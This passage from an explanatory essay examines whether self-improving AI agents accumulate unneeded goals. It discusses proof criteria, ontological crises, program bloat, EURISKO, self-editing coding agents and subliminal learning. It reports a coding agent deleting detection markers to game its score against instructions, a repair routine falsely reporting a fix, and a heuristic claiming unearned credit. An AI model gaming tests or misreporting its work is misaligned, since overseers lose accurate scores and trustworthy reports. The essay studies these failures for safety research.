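| 1 | 23 years | Practically certain |
| 3 | 500 billion years | 0.2% |
| 5 | 10 billion trillion years | 1 in 10 trillion |

Better codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. An agent can protect computation in a similar way by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues note that a program of *w* operations then needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is huge.

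These methods assume that the data consist of discrete symbols and that errors are largely independent. Finnveden and colleagues see no sign that AI systems will stop using discrete numbers. They accept that errors are not independent in large accidents, such as a meteor hitting a computer and damaging every bit at once. They would therefore also keep copies in many places and replace any that were destroyed. Formation Research, which works on the risks of lock-in, agrees that digital systems could preserve values without error, but adds that nobody has worked explicitly on the idea since.

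The argument is strong about storage, but a barnacle can arise without a storage error. A1 can approve one with a valid proof, and error correction will then protect it as well as it protects *G*. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction doesn't guard against changes that arise when a system processes data correctly. They are confident that information can be preserved but less confident that a system will stay motivated to act on it, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

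### The rest of the agent has to read the goal

In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that copying a goal exactly doesn't determine how the rest of the agent interprets it. Suppose A0's goal file contains exactly the same requirement as A1's, that the two numbers must add up to 8 and multiply to 12. A0's verifier might still reject any proof about a pair with the smaller number first. Or A0 might store its beliefs in a format that can only describe pairs with the larger number first, so it could never state a proof about (2, 6). Either way, A0 behaves as if its goal also required the larger number to come first, but anyone who inspected the goal file would find nothing wrong.

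The rule would therefore have to freeze the way the agent represents its beliefs and the procedure by which it chooses actions. This is a serious drawback, because a self-improving agent has good reason to improve both. Suppose the school-run program records each road as either open or closed, and a proposed new version would record the probability of a delay. The old version could prove that the car would reach the gate by nine, but the new one can only estimate the probability that it will, and the copied text doesn't specify how high that probability must be. Freezing the old format would prevent the improvement. Otherwise, some other part of the new version has to set the required probability, and an unnecessarily strict requirement would be a barnacle.

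### Where does the agent end?

A special rule for self-modification also needs a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out that this boundary blurs once the agent adds hardware. A processor in a shop is part of the outside world, but it becomes part of the agent at some point while it is being bought and installed. Suppose the school-run program rents a second computer to plan its routes. If it counts as part of the agent, it needs a copy of the goal, and it's hard to say why the car's satnav doesn't need one too. If it counts as a tool, the rule doesn't apply to a machine that makes most of the program's decisions.

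Clearly separating internal changes from outside actions wouldn't be enough, because the agent is part of the world and its outside actions can change it too. A rule that is stricter about internal changes than about outside actions may therefore not constrain the agent. Everitt and colleagues start from the same fact, observing that any agent with versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle modify itself if it is part of the environment it acts on.

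These objections support what the draft calls the naturalistic principle, that an agent should think of itself as part of the world and judge a change to its own code as it judges any other action, by its expected results. Demski and Garrabrant later built the same idea into their account of embedded agents, adding that an agent's parts can work against each other. An agent following this principle might well still copy its goal, because it expects worse results from changing it. But under the principle, designers shouldn't depend on a rule that applies on only one side of a line between the agent and the rest of the world.

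Giving up the boundary has a cost, because with one the Löbian obstacle is easy to avoid. The draft describes a criterion, *ψ*, that treats the two kinds of action differently:

$$\psi(a) \leftrightarrow \bigl(a\text{ is external} \rightarrow (@a \rightarrow G)\bigr) \land \bigl(a\text{ is internal} \rightarrow (@a \rightarrow \forall a'\,(@a' \rightarrow \Box[\psi(a')]))\bigr)$$

An external action must achieve the goal, while an internal change must leave the agent in a state where it takes an action only if a proof exists that the action meets *ψ*. This avoids the obstacle much as Payor's later definition of a good bot does, because the agent only has to show that a proof will exist.

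But the internal half is still an *only if* condition, like the 2013 criterion, so designers who accepted a boundary would avoid the Löbian obstacle while still allowing unneeded goals to pile up.

### Requiring the same meaning

One alternative to copying is to add a condition to the 2013 criterion. If the successor's goal is *G′*, A1 would have to prove

$$G' \leftrightarrow G$$

The criterion already requires A1 to show that A0's goal, *G′*, is strict enough. Requiring an exact copy would also make A1 show that *G′* is no stricter than *G*. When *G′* is *G* ∧ *B*, A1 must therefore prove that *G* implies *B*. If *B* says that the larger number comes first, A1 can't prove this, because (2, 6) satisfies *G* but not *B*, so A1 rejects the barnacle.

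Requiring logical equivalence instead of copying also allows rewordings that ought to be allowed. Suppose A0's goal is that two numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 40. If the sum is 8, its square, 64, equals the sum of the squares plus twice the product, so the squares add up to 40 exactly when the product is 12. A1 can therefore prove, without solving for the numbers, that the goal is equivalent to a sum of 8 and a product of 12. A literal-copy rule would forbid this wording, even if it made A0's proofs much shorter.

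A1 still accepts a redundant barnacle if it can prove that the barnacle is redundant. The proof is easy for the requirement that seven be prime. A requirement that both registers hold even numbers is also redundant, since the only solutions are 2 and 6, but A1 has to do the algebra to find out. For more complicated goals, A1 may not be able to find a proof, and no procedure can decide for every pair of arithmetical statements whether they are equivalent. A1 will then reject some harmless rewordings, so it will miss some improvements, but this doesn't damage the goal.

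It also matters which theory the proof is in. The successor A0 that requires its own theory to be consistent can never act as a result. But if A1 reasons in a stronger theory, it can prove that the requirement holds and conclude that the two goals are equivalent. To avoid this mistake, A1 would have to show that the equivalence can be proved in A0's theory.

The result also depends on what A1 may assume. If it may use everything it believes, it can prove that a ban on ferries excludes nothing in a town without ferries, so it accepts the ban. If it may use only logic and the definitions of words, it can't prove that a pair of map coordinates refers to the school gate, so it would reject a harmless change of format.

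### Requiring the successor to accept what its parent would

Equivalence between goals has the same weakness as copying, in that a successor can have an equivalent goal and a verifier that ignores some of the proofs. The second alternative avoids this by referring to what the successor accepts. A1 would have to prove that

$$\forall a \in \mathrm{Acts}_0\,\bigl(\Box[\,@a \rightarrow (\varnothing \lor G)\,] \rightarrow \mathrm{A0\ accepts}\ a\bigr)$$

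If A0's theory proves that an action leads to the null outcome or the goal, A0 must accept that action. Accepting an action here means counting it as acceptable, not taking it, because A0 can't write both (2, 6) and (6, 2). The condition rules out any barnacle that narrows what A0 accepts, whether it is in the goal file or in the code that reads it.

| Extra rule for the successor | Does "larger number first" pass as part of the goal? | Does it pass in the verifier's code? | Does the version with squares pass? |
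|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 2013 criterion) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The goal must be a literal copy | No | Yes | No |
| The goal must be logically equivalent | No | Yes | Yes |
| The successor must accept every provably acceptable action | No | No | Yes |

The extra proof doesn't run into Löb's theorem, since A1 only has to show how A0's verifier responds to valid proofs, and this doesn't depend on whether the proofs are true. But real verifiers have limited time and memory. If A0 rejects any proof longer than a million lines, it doesn't accept every provable action, so A1 would have to reject A0. A workable rule would need a length limit, such as requiring A0 to accept every valid proof of up to a million lines that its suggester offers. An agent could still lose options whose shortest proofs exceed that limit.

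The rule also doesn't cover the suggester. If the suggester never offers (2, 6), A0 will never write it, although a later version with a better suggester could. A0 might also accept both pairs but write (6, 2) whenever it has proofs for both. In the vaccine example, such a successor would accept a plan without marbles but choose the one with a trillion marbles whenever both were available. To prevent that, A1 would have to establish how A0 chooses among acceptable actions. This is close to predicting A0's choices, so it conflicts with the Vingean principle.

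Both alternatives reject welcome additions as well as unwelcome ones. Requiring informed consent from volunteers in the vaccine trials makes the goal stricter, so both would reject that requirement for the same reason they would reject the marbles.

### What is the same goal once the agent's concepts change?

All these rules assume that the parent and the successor describe the world in the same terms. An agent that learns enough may find that its goal refers to things that don't exist as it imagined them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains. The paper's example is an agent taught classical physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer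 clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The agent then can't apply its goal, even though the goal's text hasn't changed.

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal. If *U* gives a utility to each state in the old model *O*₀, the agent looks for a map *φ* from the new model *O*₁ back to *O*₀, and values each new state by the old states to which it corresponds:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi, \qquad \phi: O_1 \to O_0$$

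The map can be uncertain, matching one new state to several old ones, each with its own probability. A program searches for a map in each direction so that either model can replace the other. If it translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by predicting the effect directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The method ignores the names of the states, so it is close to the opposite of literal copying.

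He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| Position in the five-place corridor | Corresponding position in the four-place corridor |
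|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, which is the answer most people would give. A literal copy of the goal might have given a different answer. If the goal file said "position 4", an exact copy would leave the agent one step short of the new end, which de Blanc thinks is only barely plausible.

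Other goals are harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in position 2, the same map would give the new position 2 a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5. A successor that accepts only the new position 2 may have translated the goal correctly, or it may have added a requirement to stay out of the middle. The definition of a barnacle as *G* ∩ *B* can't settle which, because it compares sets drawn from the same outcomes, and the old model has no middle position. Logical equivalence can't settle it either, because A1 can't prove anything about how old and new positions relate until it assumes some link between them, and an untrusted suggester could include an extra requirement in the link it proposes.

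De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible sequences of perceptions stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and any signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. He calls his own method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. Goertzel similarly proposes that when a system changes a structure on which one of its values depends, it should supply a map from the old structure to the new, as engineers do when they reorganise a database.

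Finnveden and colleagues regard shifting concepts as an especially difficult cause of drift, and they propose keeping the original AI as well as the text of its goal. Whenever an institution was unsure how its goal applied, it could start a fresh copy of that AI, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. Several copies could hear the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. This could also help against barnacles, since a fresh copy wouldn't have the requirements its successors had picked up. But the copy would have to learn the new concepts before judging, and its conclusion may depend on who explains them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution whose copies kept disagreeing could avoid the question, and that a very cautious one could halt philosophical or even technological progress to prevent such questions from coming up.

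### Systems that never redesign themselves

Copying may still be enough for a system that never changes its own architecture. Suppose the school-run program only updates its maps and traffic records, and the family installs the same program in a second car. The same code then reads the goal in both cars, so the objection about reading no longer applies. The program also never chooses between designs for a successor, so its suggester has no chance to propose one with an extra requirement, and any barnacle would have to be there from the start.

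Copying the goal exactly works best if the goal is separate from everything the system learns. Finnveden and colleagues think such a design may be possible, for instance with an explicit utility function, but humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If an AI does the same, it has no separate goal to copy, and someone would have to preserve the whole system and reset it often. For work that takes too long for frequent resets, they suggest having more recently reset copies supervise those that have been running longer. They add that resetting AI systems could seriously wrong them if they have interests that matter morally.

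A system can also face an ontological crisis without redesigning itself, as the agent in the corridor did when it learned of a fifth position. Copying is therefore safest for a system with a fixed design and a narrow job, because its concepts are unlikely to change. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, however, were studying agents that improve the code that a copying rule would have to keep unchanged.

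## Has anything like this been observed in programs that change themselves?

Programs that change over many versions do accumulate unneeded material, but most of what researchers have observed is code. A language model can also pick up a preference from another model through training data that never mentions that preference. Nobody appears to have published a study that counts the goals gained as an agent designs its own successors over many generations, so the evidence on whether agents accumulate unneeded goals is indirect.

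### Bloat in evolved programs

Genetic programming produces programs by a process similar to evolution. A computer generates a population of random programs and scores each one on a task. Programs with higher scores, or fitness, have more offspring. Mutation changes an offspring at random, while crossover replaces a piece of one parent's code with a piece of another's. After many generations the programs may do the task well, but they also tend to become longer than necessary, which researchers call bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a standard definition: "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

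A bloated program for computing *x* + 1 might multiply *x* by 1, add 1 and then add 0 several times. If deleting a piece of code wouldn't change a program's fitness, that code is called an intron, a term from genetics.

One explanation of bloat is that introns protect a program's offspring. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), several studies have found that mutation and crossover are more likely to make a program worse than better, and that a large share of crossovers make no difference. If most of a program is useless code, a random change will probably hit that code and do no harm.

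Suppose a program needs 20 of its instructions, and each generation changes one instruction at random. If the program also has 20 useless instructions, a change is harmless half the time, so the chance of surviving ten generations undamaged is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1 per cent. With 180 useless instructions, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent. The longer program therefore leaves far more working descendants, even though it does the task no better.

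Useless code (introns) may also be easier to add than to remove. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describes a theory that introns sit mostly in the outer branches of a program, in smaller than average pieces. In this theory, crossover can remove only a small piece from there without damaging the program, but it can insert a piece of any size. Choice-altering barnacles are also easier to gain than to lose, but for a different reason.

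Some theories don't involve introns. One, listed in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013), is that there are many more long ways than short ways to write the same program, so a search that treats them as equally good will drift towards the long ones. Similarly, the original goal is only one of many that pass the 2013 criterion of action.

In 1994, Walter Tackett examined whether random change alone makes programs grow. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* reports his conclusion that average growth was proportional to the selection pressure, meaning how strongly the process favoured fitter programs. Bloat didn't occur when selection didn't depend on fitness. So selecting for performance made the programs grow, even though the extra code did nothing to improve performance.

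Bloat also occurs outside genetic programming. *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) describes it as inherent in any search over designs that can vary in length, including simulated annealing, which works on a single design and has no crossover. A self-modifying agent's code can also vary in length, so there is some reason to expect it to bloat.

Although introns do nothing now, they can matter later because they make a program harder to damage but also harder to improve. In the example with 180 useless instructions, nine in ten changes miss the working code, including changes that would have improved it.

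Researchers can control bloat by capping the size of programs, editing out useless code, using operators that produce smaller offspring, or taking size into account in selection. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* also discusses a simple algorithm that keeps one program at a time. A lenient version replaces the program with any offspring that is no worse, while a strict version requires the offspring to be better. The choice of version often makes a significant difference to bloat. The strict version resembles Hibbard's agent, which changes itself only when the change brings a gain.

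Selection can take size into account by breaking ties in favour of the shorter program, or by subtracting a penalty for length from fitness. Suppose fitness runs from 0 to 100 and the penalty is 0.1 points per instruction. A change that improves performance by 2 points but adds 30 instructions loses 3 points for length, so selection rejects a real improvement. A rule that only breaks ties would accept the change, even if 29 of the 30 instructions did nothing. A length penalty would be less effective against unneeded goals than against unneeded code, since a very short requirement can exclude many options.

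The programs in these experiments accumulate code. The fitness test acts as their goal, and evolution can't alter it because it is outside the programs. An intron is therefore most like a redundant barnacle.

### EURISKO and the heuristic that took credit

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could change the rules guiding its own search. His earlier program, AM, looked for interesting ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to investigate. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's eventual limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat therefore built EURISKO to study and modify heuristics.

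EURISKO stored each concept as a record with several slots, including one called Worth that held a rating of up to 1,000. The journalist George Johnson reports that while EURISKO was designing fleets for a space-battle game called Traveller, the rating for energy guns eventually fell from 500 to 100, after a number of battles had shown how easily armour could protect ships from them. Another slot named the concept's creator. At first every creator slot contained the name Lenat, but more and more came to hold the names of the heuristics that had produced the new concepts.

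According to an often-repeated story, one heuristic in EURISKO gained a very high rating without discovering anything, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. The story is plausible because EURISKO kept both ratings and credit in its own files, as Johnson describes. But it is one anecdote, and it doesn't show how often such things happened.

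If the story is right, a useless heuristic's rating rose because EURISKO rewarded heuristics for being listed as contributors. EURISKO didn't acquire a goal of taking credit, and the heuristic had no goals of its own. The heuristic resembles the glass company's software in the vaccine example, which gets its requirement adopted without improving the vaccine. The fitness test in genetic programming is harder to exploit this way because the evolving programs can't edit it.

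### Coding agents that edit themselves

Several recent systems use a language model to improve the program around it. This program, often called a scaffold, contains the model's instructions, its tools and the steps it follows. In the three systems described here, the agent edits its own scaffold but not the language model, and the system tests the result on programming tasks.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 required proof that a change would be beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that they test changes instead because, in practice, nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Even a new testing tool might help with one kind of task and confuse the agent on another.

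The system keeps an archive of every working version. Any of them can become a parent, though the system favours those that score well and have few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't outperform its parent.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe a system called SICA that is more selective. The best version so far writes the next one, and a utility function determines which version is best:

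$$U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

Here *s* is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, *c* is the cost of each problem in dollars and *t* is the time it takes in seconds. Running out of time halves the result.

Wang and colleagues developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which pools the test results of a version and all its descendants, then usually picks a parent whose line has done well. They found that the scores used by SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine were only weakly related to how well a version's descendants later performed. On one set of tasks, the correlations were 0.44 for SICA's measure and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's, compared with 0.78 for their own.

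All three systems improved. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems from Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

| System | Which version becomes the next parent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Any in the archive, favouring high scores and few offspring | 20.0% to 50.0% | 14.2% to 30.7% |
| SICA | The best so far on score, cost and time | 17% to 53% (50 tasks) | Not in its own tests |
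| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Usually one whose descendants have done well | 40.0% to 56.7% (60 tasks) | 20.3% to 30.5% |

These figures aren't directly comparable because the systems used different language models and tasks. When Wang and colleagues started all three from the same agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 tasks (56.7 per cent), the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 (53.3 per cent) and SICA 30 (50.0 per cent).

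Much of the code these agents added was clearly useful. The best version from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that run, which was about twice the starting agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer language model, it solved 59.5 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent with the same model. Code that did nothing, or that only exploited one benchmark, wouldn't produce gains like these.

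### What survived that nobody needed?

Selection by test results lets some useless or harmful code through. Twice in the ancestry of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, a new version scored lower than its parent, yet later versions built on it. The system is designed to allow this because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible.

SICA penalizes waste, but only very slightly if the waste is small. A useless routine that added one cent to the cost of each problem would lower *U* by 0.00025, the same as a drop of 0.05 percentage points on the benchmarks. The scores are far too noisy for such a small change to be noticeable. Three consecutive versions of SICA solved 44, 27 and then 53 per cent of their SWE-bench tasks.

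Over 15 rounds, the average amount of text SICA processed per problem rose from 240,000 tokens (word fragments) to 300,000, while the average cost fell from $1.91 to $1.70. This is weak evidence of steady growth, because the tenth version used only 220,000 tokens. The longer inputs may also have helped. Still, SICA processed more text at a lower cost, so penalizing an agent for cost won't necessarily limit how much text it processes.

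Robeyns and colleagues also tried SICA on mathematics and science questions, where it improved little. Some versions added crude components meant to make the model reason more carefully. The researchers suspect that these components lowered performance by interrupting a model that already reasoned well on its own. The human-designed starting scaffold may have had the same fault. It averaged 76 per cent across the two sets of questions, while the reasoning model alone scored 87 per cent on one and 79 per cent on the other.

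Wang and colleagues read their agents' changes and found odder leftovers. Many agents saved a record of their latest changes in a file inside their own code. When an agent later changed that file, the next record included the earlier one, with several layers of plus and minus signs marking edits to edits. One such file added 727 lines, including the results of 29 tests. The record inside it shows the agent deleting the code that writes these records, so the agent kept a record it would no longer update.

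The researchers found these files "mind-bending" to read, but thought they might help an agent see how its changes affect later ones, so it is unclear whether the files are waste. A function in the same agent that is supposed to repair errors is more clearly waste. If a module is missing, the function records that it "would attempt" to install it, but skips the installation, according to a comment, to avoid side effects. It then reports that it has attempted an automatic repair, and the agent logs this and carries on, although nothing has been repaired.

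The closest thing to an unneeded requirement in these systems is a restriction on a tool. Zhang and colleagues published the code from one attempt to let an agent edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. The new tool cancels an edit if the result is less than 30 per cent similar to the original, if the number of lines changes by more than half, or if the first or last three lines change too much. It could therefore block a long comment at the top of a file, even when the task called for one.

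This restriction can change what the agent does, as a choice-altering barnacle would. But it applies to a tool, not to the agent's goal, and the agent could get around it by replacing the whole file or using the command line. Another attempt at the same feature made the tool replace a piece of text only if it occurred exactly once. That restriction, however, prevents the agent from editing the wrong place, and many later improvements built on the version that had it.

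### An agent that interfered with its own score

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to fix a fault in its language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted the call as invented.

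One version reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented tool calls, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent calls, but the program could no longer detect them. Another version left the markers in place and scored 1.67 by handling the invented calls, for example by deleting them from the model's text.

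Selection would favour the version with the perfect score, much as EURISKO reportedly favoured the heuristic that took credit. This is closer to goal drift than to a barnacle, because the agent replaced the intended result with a higher score instead of fixing the fault and then adding something else. The researchers hid the scoring functions from the agent, and they report that such tricks were more frequent when it could see those functions.

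Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, but they warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex code that people can't understand. They also warn that a benchmark which omits safety could make misaligned behaviour worse over successive generations. Selecting agents by how well their descendants perform, as Wang and colleagues do, might catch some additions that make later improvement harder, but it wouldn't catch an addition whose harm never showed up in the benchmark.

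### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

The best evidence that one AI can pass on an unneeded preference comes from work on "subliminal learning", which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, use the same basic procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats.
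2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. They put 50 questions to the student, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal far more often than before, although it was trained only on numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also describes a control in which a second student learns from numbers generated by a teacher with no favourite animal. If only the first student's answers change, training on numbers in general can't be the cause.

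In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. They trained it with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's original parameters alone and learns a correction to them. A number called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. The preference was strongest at a middling rank:

| Rank of the correction | Answers that mention wolves |
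|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended heavily on the model's standing instruction. A student trained with an instruction saying it was Qwen, its real name, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 12.9 per cent without it. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and is an unstable way for behaviour to spread.

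Cloud and colleagues had also found that the effect didn't appear when the teacher and student came from different original models, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises the theory behind this. If the student starts close enough to the teacher, a small training step that makes its numbers more like the teacher's also moves its parameters towards sharing the teacher's trait.

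Newer experiments cast doubt on both limits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference can pass between models with different starting parameters, training text, sizes and designs, and that LoRA isn't necessary. These experiments used base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further as chat assistants. Nief and colleagues used models with that further training, so both results could be right. Either way, it now looks like a shared starting model can help the transfer but isn't strictly required.

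The effect extends beyond animals and numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates it on seven new tasks, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it in models that handle images as well as text. In one of the vision-language tests, the student of a biased teacher chose the teacher's favourite 40.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.5 per cent for a control student. The effect's strength varied with the preference, the model and how the teacher generated its numbers.

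Subliminal learning is much closer to the barnacle problem than bloat is, because it passes a preference from one model to the next. The filter resembles a verifier with the wrong test. It checks that each item contains only numbers, and every item passes, yet the student ends up liking wolves, which its training data never mentioned. But people, not a model, gave the teacher its preference and decided to train the student.

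### Do inherited preferences build up?

For preferences to pile up, each generation would have to keep most of what it inherited and add something new. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, from August 2026, still listed whether traits survive repeated rounds as a question worth studying. The following month, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reported experiments with chains of models in which each student taught the next. A trait that reached the first student weakened slowly but was still present in later generations.

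The paper compares this with a study of seven traits, which seems to have had similar results. Those traits weakened or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. The comparison is loose because in that study the traits could appear openly in the training text, and another model judged their strength.

Slow weakening would limit a build-up but wouldn't prevent one. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the strength of every preference it inherits and picks up one new preference of strength 1. After *n* generations, the total strength is

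$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1} = \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If *r* is 0.9, the total levels off near 10 however long the chain, but if *r* is 1, it grows by 1 every generation without limit. Agents in the 2013 model resemble the case where *r* is 1, because each one refuses any successor that would relax its requirements. The students in these chains do nothing to protect a preference, so it can fade.

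The calculation assumes that new preferences keep arriving, which the chain experiments don't test. These experiments come closest to a measurement over generations, but they measure whether one preference that researchers planted at the start lasts, not how many preferences a line of models accumulates.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent can also change its behaviour by rewriting its context, meaning the instructions and notes that its language model reads before acting. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) proposes that agents build up detailed "playbooks" of advice from their experience. This is meant to keep notes from becoming too short, which can happen in two ways. Methods that optimise instructions tend to settle on brief, general ones, and a model that has to rewrite all its notes at every step may suddenly compress them into a much shorter summary. In a case study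 on the AppWorld benchmark, this compression lost a great deal of information and performance dropped sharply.

Keeping everything also causes problems. *GenericAgent* (2026) points out that models have more trouble finding information in the middle of a long input than near its beginning or end, and that irrelevant text competes with useful text for the model's attention. Even if a model could read inputs of any length, there would still be a tradeoff between completeness and brevity. When Wang and colleagues ran SICA, it repeatedly produced inputs too long for its language model after 360 of a planned 800 tests. They don't report how much of that text was unnecessary.

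These accounts show that notes can grow and that long notes can do harm, but they don't include a count of unneeded instructions. It would often be hard to tell which instructions are unneeded. Suppose the school-run program gets stuck behind a tractor on Mill Lane and writes itself a note to avoid that road. It can ignore the note once the harvest is over if it treats it as advice about traffic, but if it treats the note as a rule, it will keep avoiding an empty road, and the note will have become an unneeded goal that affects its choices.

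An agent can easily lose its notes, unlike the requirements in the 2013 model. A rewrite that shortens the program's notes might remove the rule about Mill Lane, but it might equally remove the line requiring the children to arrive by nine, which would be goal drift. Systems that summarise their own instructions therefore have less reason to accumulate unneeded goals than the 2013 agents do, but they are not guaranteed to keep the original one.

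### Who sets the goals of successors today?

People still set the goals in all of these experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes without a person reviewing each one first, but Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks and wrote the code that maintains the archive and selects parents. The agents can't edit that code. Robeyns and colleagues decided how much SICA should value accuracy, speed and low cost.

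*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This brings them closer to the agents in the 2013 draft, since the procedure can affect which changes later versions make, but it isn't the same as letting an agent decide what its successors should value.

AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure measures research work, so it doesn't show that Claude decides what later models should value. But the experiments with numbers suggest that a model that writes some of its successor's training data could influence the successor's preferences without deciding them.

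## Can the growth be bounded?

Engineers could limit the growth of an agent's goals in several ways, but they would first have to decide what to measure. An addition to the goal can lengthen its description, make the agent perform worse on its original goal, or change which outcomes the agent accepts, and it can do any one of these without the others. To measure changes in what the school-run program accepts, engineers might list 1,000 trips that the original version would accept and count how many its latest successor rejects. The share it rejects is a simple measure of the distance between the two goals.

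| Addition | Extra length | Loss by the original goal | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty true statements about prime numbers | 40 lines | None | 0 |
| An even number of left turns | 1 line | None, if another route gets there by nine | About 0.5 |
| No ferries, once the family lives on an island | 1 line | The children miss school every day | 1 |

The distance depends on which trips are on the list. Before the family moved, the ferry ban's distance would have been 0, measured over a list of their ordinary trips.

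### Judging every successor by the original goal

Suppose the original agent scores 100 by its utility function *U*, and each version may score up to 3 points less than its parent. Ten generations can then lose 30 points, although no parent accepted a loss of more than 3. If every successor must instead score above 95 by the original *U*, the total loss never exceeds 5, however many generations there are. Let *U*₀ be the original agent's score and *U*ₙ the score after *n* generations. If each version may lose up to δ compared with its parent, the limit grows with *n*:

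$$U_0 - U_n \le n\delta$$

If each version may lose up to *L* compared with the original, the limit stays the same:

$$U_0 - U_n \le L$$

Few designers would knowingly allow a loss of 3 points per generation, but losses too small to detect also add up. Suppose an agent tolerates no loss but can't detect one smaller than 0.05 points. Over a thousand generations, the total loss could reach nearly 50 points if the agent compares each successor only with its parent, but at most 5.05 if it compares each one with the original standard of 95.

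A fixed standard becomes less demanding as the agent improves. If later versions can score 150, an unneeded goal could lower a successor's score by 54 points, to 96, and the successor would still pass. The agent could prevent this by requiring each successor to score within 5 points of the best version so far, as measured by the original *U*.

This limits losses in *U* but not the distance between goals. The plan that turned a hospital's glass into marbles scored 100, so a successor that preferred it would pass. To limit distance as well, engineers could require every successor to accept at least 900 of the 1,000 listed trips. Here too the choice of baseline matters, because if each successor were compared with its parent and could reject 1 per cent of the trips the parent accepted, the number accepted could fall to about 366 after a hundred generations. The 900-trip rule avoids this, but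 it protects only the situations on the list, and it can't stop a successor from choosing the marbles when it also accepts other plans.

Someone also has to apply the test. A successor that maximises *U* + *B* might want to give up 10 points of *U* for 20 points of *B*. The test forbids this, so the successor has a reason to remove it. The designers would have to keep the test, and the record of the original goal, where the agent can't change them.

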